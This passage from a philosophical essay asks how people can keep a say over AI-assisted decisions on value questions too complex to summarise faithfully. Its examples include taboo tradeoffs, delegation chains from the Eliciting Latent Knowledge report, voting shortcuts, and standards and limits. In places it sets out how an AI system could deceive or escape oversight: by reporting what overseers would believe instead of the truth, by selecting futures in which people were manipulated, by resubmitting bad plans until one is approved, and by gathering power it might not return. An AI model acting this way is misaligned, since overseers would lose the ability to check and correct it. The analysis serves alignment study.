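People object to some value questions even when the questions are short and clear. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question morally offensive, not just confusing or difficult.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on reactions like this. In one, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital manager who could save a five-year-old boy by paying for a liver transplant. In half the versions, the transplant would cost a million dollars, which Robert could instead spend on other hospital needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. This is a taboo tradeoff, because it sets a life against money. In the other half, he could instead save another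 child, which is a tragic tradeoff between two lives. The versions also varied which option he chose and whether he decided quickly or after a long struggle.

Participants were outraged when Robert chose the money. They thought better of him for struggling over a choice between two children, but worse of him for struggling over a choice between a child and money, even if he saved the child. Taboo tradeoffs also led people to reaffirm their own values, for instance by supporting organ donation. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing.

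More time to deliberate may therefore make such a question worse, since people seem to feel that a decent person wouldn't need the time. But the participants were judging someone else and didn't have to run a hospital on a limited budget.

Much of the offense may come from the unit a value is compressed into. According to *What's bad is easy*, people typically treat a tradeoff as taboo when they are asked to express what they value in an unfamiliar unit, such as freedom in dollars. To learn how much the resident cares about the night cleaners without asking for a price, an AI system could describe two budgets, one with a night bus and one with a second nurse at the clinic, and ask which she would choose.

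People may also be less firm than their outrage suggests. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that they often go along with a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine or tragic. In Robert's case, for example, the equipment and doctors would presumably save other patients, and a version that said how many would present the same facts as a choice between lives.

If someone changes her answer when the description changes, at least one of the two descriptions is unfaithful. The second may correct the first by including lives that the first left out, or it may wear down an objection that she would keep after more thought. Tetlock describes the reframing as rhetorical, and people can go along with something without approving of it.

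People can also oppose a trade because of its expected effects. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about this research, says that 90 percent of survey respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoption. Some of them may object to selling a kidney under any conditions, while others may worry about who would sell. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes an experiment in which participants read one paragraph saying that legal sales would end the kidney shortage but that mostly the poor would sell their kidneys.

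An AI system could also ask whether someone would still object if the sellers were not mostly poor. If she would, the system can record her verdict that no price is acceptable. So a short question can easily capture a refusal to trade, as long as it allows that answer.

Some people also refuse to use certain facts. In two of the other experiments by Tetlock and colleagues, people strongly committed to racial equality were the least likely to use statistics linked to race in their judgments, and the angriest at those who did. They might think that such statistics have no place in a fair decision, even if accurate, and that a summary with every fact that helps to predict the outcome would therefore include too much.

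### Experiences that people have to have first

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone could rationally decide to become a vampire. In her example, everyone who has become one recommends it, but they now have a vampire's tastes. A human can't know what life as a vampire would be like, and becoming one would change their preferences. Paul argues that having a first child is similar, because a woman can't know beforehand what it will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about.

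More explanation may not fill this gap. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist has learned all the physical facts about color but has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Conitzer applies the idea to AI. A system could be far better than people at every kind of reasoning and still not know what it is like to be human. In that case, people would have information that the system needed and that they couldn't give it by explaining.

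Critics of Paul reply that people can learn a lot from others without sharing their experience. If most people similar to the resident regretted moving to a remote village, she has a good reason to stay in the city, even if she can't imagine village life. People also have reasons that don't depend on how an experience feels. Someone who wants to spend her life at sea can reasonably decide against having children without knowing what it would be like to raise them.

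Paul accepts that such evidence exists, but she thinks people give up something important if they follow it over their own view of their future. She suggests they choose partly by whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

Other people's reports are less helpful when the experience changes a person's values. Suppose the resident would reject village life beforehand but love it after a year. Full understanding may require having lived there, and by then she would be judging with different values. J*, her fully informed verdict, could be the one she would give before or after that year, and she couldn't work out which should count by studying further.

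Oregon's telephone survey had a version of this problem. Many of the people who rated life in a wheelchair had presumably never used one, and people with disabilities often rate their lives higher than others expect. This may be because they know something that others don't, or because what they want has changed.

For many public decisions, though, it is enough to hear from someone who has had the experience. The resident can learn from night-shift hospital cleaners what the walk home is like at two in the morning.

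### Problems that are too hard for any reasoner

Some moral problems would be too hard for an AI system as well as for a person, at least if they had to find the best answer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys results on how the work needed to solve such problems grows with their size.

Stenseke begins with a salad bar whose ingredients interact, as the rail line and the housing did. You might love both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and hate them together, so you have to consider every combination to be sure of finding the best. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take 34 years at one per second. Someone who could judge a billion per second would finish fifty ingredients in 13 days, but sixty would take about 37 years. (The paper says 37 billion years, which is a slip.)

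The number of possible plans of action grows in the same way. If order matters as well, n actions can be arranged in n! ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten actions and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

Other results concern the facts that a moral decision depends on. In a large network of uncertain causes, calculating the probability of an effect, even approximately, can be intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Some problems about planning indefinitely in a partly observable world are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

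He also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, under which moral thinking has to stay within what the thinker can compute. If a moral theory requires people to do what they could never work out, he suggests revising it so that it can guide them.

These results show that no method can guarantee the best answer to every problem of a given type in a reasonable time, but not that any actual question is hard. A computer can instantly score the 1,024 combinations of ten projects once it has people's values for them, and larger problems may be manageable too if only a few of the parts interact. Stenseke warns that the results may have limited relevance for many real AI systems, and that people probably don't make moral decisions by searching through every possible plan.

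Finding a good plan is also most of the difficulty, and an AI system can do that part. For many hard problems, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. A computer might need a week to find a timetable that gives every night worker a way home within the city's budget, but the resident could check it route by route, or compare it with two alternatives. She couldn't confirm that it was the best possible timetable, but the computer might not be able to either.

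If a transit plan has sixty parts that can all affect one another, nobody could compare every combination, so J* can't be the verdict of someone who has. The most we can aim for with a faithful summary is the verdict a person would give if she fully understood the best plans anyone has found.

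## Can people still have a say in a question that cannot be compressed?

When a question can't be shortened without distorting it, people can still influence the outcome by answering a different one. A resident who can't judge which design for a whole transit network is better can choose an engineer to judge for her. She can also insist that, whatever the city builds, nobody loses their ride home at night.

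These substitutes help only if she can answer them well and her answers still control something she cares about. Her answer to an easy substitute may control very little, because the questions whose answers control a lot may be as hard as the original.

### Choosing who decides

People often pick someone else to answer hard questions for them, as patients do when they choose a surgeon. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) extend this idea to AI systems whose actions affect the distant future. Most of their report is about getting a system to state its predictions honestly, including predictions about things no camera would show. In an appendix, they suppose researchers have managed this for plain questions, such as whether someone will have eaten by tomorrow night. They then ask how such answers could guide a system when people can't judge its long-term effects,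 perhaps because they lack the concepts. For example, people today may not be able to tell whether an alien form of life would matter morally.

Their approach is a form of indirect normativity, which defines a system's goals through a procedure for working out what is good instead of a description of what is good. In a simplified version, it goes like this:

1. The system considers many actions and predicts what each would do to the resident over the next 24 hours.
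2. She asks it about these possible versions of herself and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most.
3. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on for a very long time. The system predicts all of these later choices.
4. The last person in the chain judges the long-term results, and the system takes the action that this person would like best.

Suppose she will miss a meal tomorrow if the system leaves a door unlocked, and will eat if it locks it. Other things equal, she hands over to the version of herself who has eaten. She would usually choose a future self, but she could name someone else if she were about to die or thought that person wiser. A family, a firm or a neighborhood could also take her place.

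Each day's judgment has to be small enough for one person to hold in mind, so the scheme is a kind of factoring that splits a question by date instead of by subject. Unlike people who each spend 15 minutes on one branch of a tree, the delegates have years to learn. Someone late in the chain may have concepts that the resident lacks, so the scheme could handle some questions that ordinary factoring can't.

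Whether this is deference depends on who gives the final answer. A system that predicts the last delegate's verdict and acts on it has not deferred to anyone. But Christiano and colleagues don't expect a system to predict the views of distant people in any detail. They expect it to keep people safe, gain influence that it could use in many ways, and hold that influence until people work out what they want. Those later people would then rule for themselves, and the resident would have ruled only on who came next.

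The scheme rests on four stated assumptions:

- A system can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it pursues complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later people to work out what is good, and meanwhile do the basics according to current moral views.
- The system can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report does.
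- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that kind.

The second assumption is itself a large value question. Someone with a fatal disease might not accept a future in which the most capable systems mostly wait.

### Small errors and hidden influence

Fifty years contain about 18,250 daily handovers. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning the chain toward something the resident would hate, and that nobody later turns it back. The chance that this never happens is

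0.9999¹⁸²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16.

The real chance could be better, because a delegate who notices a change for the worse can pick a successor who will reverse it. But a delegate whose own values have drifted may see nothing to reverse. As with the self-torturer's dial, each day's change could be too small to notice.

Christiano and colleagues consider this risk reasonable and essentially inevitable. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they can only hope to reach good conclusions eventually through a similar chain of choices. Christiano and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether the chain leads anywhere good, with or without AI. The comparison is fair when people change on their own, but it is less reassuring when a powerful system searches through many possible tomorrows, because the search may turn up a rare one in which somebody has talked the person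 living in it into something.

In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person concludes that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong. Honest answers to plain questions don't help either, because the advertisement's effect on her values looks like chance to anyone who doesn't understand how it works.

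Their tentative answer uses the fact that such manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Before she watches anything, the person has no strong preference among the many advertisements she might see, so the system should average over all the futures that look equally good to her. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements. After 999 of them she would rate a world full of paperclips at −10, and after the marketer's she would rate it at +100. The average is

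(999 × (−10) + 100) ÷ 1,000 = −9.89.

The system should therefore treat that world as bad, even though nobody has found out how the advertisement works.

Averaging can also go wrong. Suppose people stay sane only in air much like today's and slowly lose their minds in most other mixtures. Averaging over many atmospheres would then make madness count as the proper result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let an argument override the average, for instance that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. A similar problem arises if only one book in a thousand would convince the resident that she had been treating animals badly. Her change of mind would be averaged away along with the paperclips, unless someone could tell the good argument from the clever advertisement.

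The system must also be able to determine what would have happened if its rivals had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues expect that this may remain an open problem even after systems report their predictions honestly.

It might also be easier for a system to make future people content than to serve them well. One proposal would remove this incentive by having people in one possible future judge a different one. Making a world's inhabitants easy to please would then not raise that world's score. But the judges might not want the same things as the people who live there.

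### Following a trusted signal

In November 1988, Californians faced 29 statewide propositions, five of which were about insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, the insurance industry sponsored two of the five and trial lawyers sponsored another. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader was behind the fourth, Proposition 103, and a state assemblyman and an insurance executive were behind the fifth. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988) reported a survey in which 81 percent of people thought television commercials had made the insurance measures more confusing.

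Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about these measures and found that some badly informed people had used a shortcut, knowing where the insurance industry stood, and had voted much like relatively well-informed people. On all five measures, their votes were within 2.5 percentage points of those of the best-informed group. Voters who knew neither the measures nor the industry's position were between 8 and 49 points away. The survey's knowledge score gave credit for some blank answers, so it may have counted guessers as well informed. Under a stricter score, the result was weaker but in the same direction, with voters who had the shortcut three to eight points away and those without it 11 to 36.

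A voter who uses this shortcut only has to judge whether measures that are good for insurers tend to be bad for her. That is a small question, and she has her own insurance bills as evidence. In the notation from earlier, s(q) is a single line, "The industry opposes this", which leaves out what the measure would do. It can still be faithful across many measures, as long as the industry understands them and still wants the opposite of what she wants.

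This challenges step 2 of the argument, which requires the voter to grasp what separates the options. Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that a reasoned choice doesn't need full information, but that "it requires the ability to predict the consequences of actions" (quoted in Newswise 1998). On their view, the voter can rule on insurance reform if she can tell which side will leave her better off.

But a vote based on a signal reveals little about the voter's reasons. Proposition 103, which promised to cut rates by 20 percent, passed with 51 percent of the vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Public’s Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds* reports that the industry's lawyers then argued to the state Supreme Court that people had voted for the measure only because of the cut, so if the court struck down the cut, it should strike down the rest too. Someone who had voted yes because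 insurers opposed the measure had not expressed a view on whether the rest should stand without the cut. In the poll the article covers, nearly two-thirds of people said that passing the measure had been a good thing, although most doubted they would ever see the cut. This is mild evidence that the vote matched what people thought later.

Signals also compete with other messages. The industry spent $60 million on its campaign, and on election night the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that the campaign had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that Nader's measure might raise their rates. A voter who believed the advertisements without knowing who had paid for them would have mistakenly voted with the industry instead of against it.

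The political scientist Larry Bartels found in 1996 that shortcuts such as party labels did not make up for missing information in presidential elections. Using surveys from six elections, he estimated how each person would have voted if fully informed. People's actual probabilities of voting for a candidate differed from these estimates by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters.

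Both findings can be true. Voters can learn a lot about an insurance measure from an insurer's position on it, but they learn less about a president from a party label, which has to cover everything the president might do. Both studies compare people with voters who know more facts, so neither shows how anyone would have voted after a month of study with a patient expert, which is closer to J*.

The resident could use signals for the transit question too. If the hospital cleaners' union opposes design A, she learns that the design has some problem for night workers, even if every summary she has read leaves out the night service. The union is a good signal because she knows what it wants and it has reason to know the timetable. An AI system's recommendation is a worse signal until people know what the system aims at and how well it has answered questions they could check.

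### Committing to an option

Chang proposes that designers build machines that recognize hard choices and bring people in when they meet one. In a hard choice, two options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Other designs instead give a person a fixed role, such as starting or stopping a weapon. Some engineers would prefer to limit machines to giving information. A career app, for example, might tell you what share of people like you have succeeded as lawyers and as graphic designers, and leave the choice to you. Chang doubts that any government could enforce such a limit worldwide, and banks already let algorithms decide who gets a mortgage.

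Chang's view directly opposes the claim that people can rule only on questions they can reduce to a tradeoff and weigh. Chang would have people decide the questions where even the most thorough weighing leaves neither option ahead. They would answer by making a commitment, which on Chang's view creates a reason, rather than by reporting the result of a comparison.

The limit in step 3 matters less under Chang's proposal, because a commitment doesn't require anyone to add up the considerations and find that they favor one side. But the resident still has to understand what she is committing to. If she commits to design A without learning that it ends the night service, she has committed to something other than what the city will build. For a transit plan with sixty parts, the system would still have to describe both designs well enough for her to commit to one of them.

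The machine also has to identify these choices correctly. Offering a few benches can rule out a tie, but it can't show whether a person finds the two designs on a par or has lost track of what they are. The machine could give her more time and help and see whether she forms a preference. If it skips this step, it may ask her to commit on a question she could have settled by learning more.

A second mistake is to treat the commitment as information about her values. If she commits to design B, the system shouldn't conclude that B was better all along, or recommend B to the next city with the same choice, where people could reasonably commit to A.

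Commitments are also more personal than most public decisions. Someone who commits to a career in law lives with the result herself, but a council that commits to design B binds residents who would have committed to A. Those residents may accept the decision if they had a vote, but losing the vote doesn't give them a reason to share the commitment.

### Ruling on limits and standards

The resident could leave the design to the system and rule only on what it must not change. In one of Conitzer's memoirs, humans serve the ants under a rule like this. The Ant Hill is a "sacred concept", so the humans may not alter the structure of ant hills or move the ants into space, but otherwise they may act as they see fit. They have covered Mars with laboratories and put many other planets to use, though the ants don't know what a planet is. They also guard against new diseases, have begun to deal with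 meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and are working on steering the Earth to safety as the sun changes.

The ants only need to care about the hill, which they can do without knowing what a meteorite is. Likewise, the resident can require that every night worker have a way home, and leave the system to search among the plans that meet this condition.

But a limit keeps the meaning it had for the people who set it, and a precise one can block improvements. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets, even in slightly different hills, which the rule forbids. If the resident protects the night bus, she may rule out a cheap taxi service that would take cleaners to their doors. A looser limit, such as "a way home", would allow the taxis, but it would give part of the decision back to the system, which would have to judge whether a forty-minute walk along a lit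 road counts.

A protected concept may also fail to match anything in the world. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. A system that has worked out that ghosts don't exist can't easily tell how to respect those people's wishes. A limit also gives no guidance on anything it doesn't cover. In the memoir, countless humans across the galaxy spend their lives keeping one species safe, but no ant ever considered whether the galaxy should be used that way.

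People can also set standards for judging an AI system's proposals. Heidari and Mohseni recommend this for science, on the assumption that AI will do research better than people. They would let AI propose research questions, while people set the standards, adopt proposals only for reasons they can state, keep real authority to reject them, and make any overrides public so that others can contest them. A field may have thousands of drug candidates to test, and nobody can observe whether a researcher chose one or just took the system's top-ranked candidate, so they would have a named researcher answer for each choice.

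They also suggest a standard that people could apply to a whole field. A finding is verified if accepted methods have confirmed it, and understood if members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it. AI may produce verified findings faster than people can understand them, and each field would decide how large a gap between verified and understood findings to accept. Its members could decide this without examining every finding, but they would need some idea of what could go wrong if they relied on results nobody understood.

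The general difficulty with standards is that a short one can have a long list of consequences. A resident who insists that nobody wait more than 20 minutes for a bus may not realize that the city can afford this only by closing three lines. Before she settles on her standard, the system could show her some plans it excludes, including a few she would otherwise like. She would then be judging a sample of the consequences, which someone would have to choose.

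The authority to reject a plan is also weaker than it sounds if she can't see what is wrong with it. Suppose she mistakenly approves a bad plan 5 percent of the time, and the system keeps submitting new ones until she says yes. If her mistakes are independent, the chance that she approves at least one of 20 bad plans is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A limit on resubmissions would help more here than a longer explanation of each plan, unless the explanation made her mistakes much rarer.

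### Predicting what people would say

In the last of Conitzer's memoirs, humans have set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to work out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The narrator, a spaceship engineer, helps accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The Council decided that the ants would probably like this, though its members disagreed. It gave up on asking the ants long ago. It now interprets their behavior and whatever limited communication is possible, and there are many theories about how to interpret them.

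However careful the Council is, it isn't deferring to the ants, because no ant judges anything here. Its approach may still be a decent way to treat someone nobody can ask. Relatives of an unconscious patient do something similar when they try to decide as he would have. But they can draw on what he said when he could understand such choices. The Council has nothing like that to draw on, because no ant has ever understood space travel.

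Conitzer points out that the Council might simply maximize the ants' pleasure minus their pain. This would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants wanted. He adds that people might be more comfortable with such a council if moral realism is true, meaning there are facts about right and wrong for a superintelligent system to discover. Even then, they might not like what it found. He asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that were the right course of action.

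Prediction is more useful for large questions, because people can check it. A city could have a system predict what a thousand residents would decide after careful thought, then give fifty of them a month to study the question, with a planner to consult, and compare their decisions with the predictions. Heidari and Mohseni welcome systems that gather people's preferences and propose research priorities, as long as people still deliberate about the important ones. A prediction can start that discussion without replacing it, as in their example of the election.

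For questions outside people's concepts, there is no such check, and good results on easier questions may not carry over. In the main example in the report by Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people train it to answer questions about what has happened there, using simple cases in which they can tell from the video. A system that states what it predicts has happened to the diamond would answer correctly in all these cases, but so would one that states what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people most need the truth. If people mislabel some training cases, the second system fits their labels better than the first does.

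A council of AI systems could have the same flaw. One method might predict what people would want if they understood an option, while another might predict what they would say after hearing a soothing explanation of it. The two methods could agree on every question people can check and still disagree on questions they can't, such as the one about the starships.

### Waiting

A city can also leave a question open until people are better able to answer it. Suppose a new line would require it to demolish the old market. The line is worth 10 if the residents would approve of it with full understanding and −10 if they wouldn't, and the chance that they would is 60 percent. If the city builds now, the expected value is

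0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the city waits until they know, it builds only when they approve, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 4. If the city could easily undo the damage, so that a mistake meant a loss of 1 instead of 10, building now would be worth 5.6, and waiting would gain only 0.4 before subtracting the loss from the delay. So waiting is most valuable before a step that nobody can undo.

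The person who decides to wait needs to judge only whether the options will still exist later and what would be lost by waiting. These are mostly questions of fact, and an AI system can help with them. But waiting improves the answer only if people will learn something in the meantime. It doesn't help them choose between two designs that are on a par, or answer a question that will always be beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues are hopeful because future people can build better tools and grow and change over many generations. If those people still can't solve the problem, Christiano and colleagues write, "there's not really any hope for a solution." Conitzer also mentions a long period of reflection as one way to make progress on the philosophical problems, if people can avoid a race to build superintelligent AI.

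The harm can be severe. In another of his memoirs about the fungus, the humans identify it but keep to the jobs they have always done for the ants. After many colonies have collapsed, the humans have fewer bridges to build and so more time to study.

Heidari and Mohseni face a similar objection, since a rule that slows research may delay a cure, and people may die as a result. They reply that doctors can use a treatment while researchers work out why it works, as with anesthesia. They also concede that in an extreme emergency people may reasonably prefer speed to understanding. A city can often divide a decision in the same way. It could run buses along the planned route for a year before demolishing anything, and residents would then judge a service they had used.

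Keeping options open isn't neutral, though. To keep the rail line possible, the city has to stop landowners from building along the route, and they bear that loss even if the line is never built. The city can't protect every possible route, so someone has to choose which options to keep.

The difficulty is greater for AI systems. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a system that waits on people's behalf must also gain influence, because rivals that don't wait might otherwise settle the future first. People would have to let it become very powerful before anyone had decided what the power was for, and trust it to give that power up to them later. If it didn't, they might not get another chance to decide.

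Some choices can't wait, because leaving things alone is also irreversible. If the only company that runs night buses will close next month, the city loses the service unless it acts. The resident then has to compare two permanent losses, the night service and whatever the city would give up to save it. That may be a much smaller question than which transit network is best, and she can answer it if she understands both losses. If she doesn't, the city will have to act without her ruling, but it can at least choose the action easiest to reverse once she can rule.
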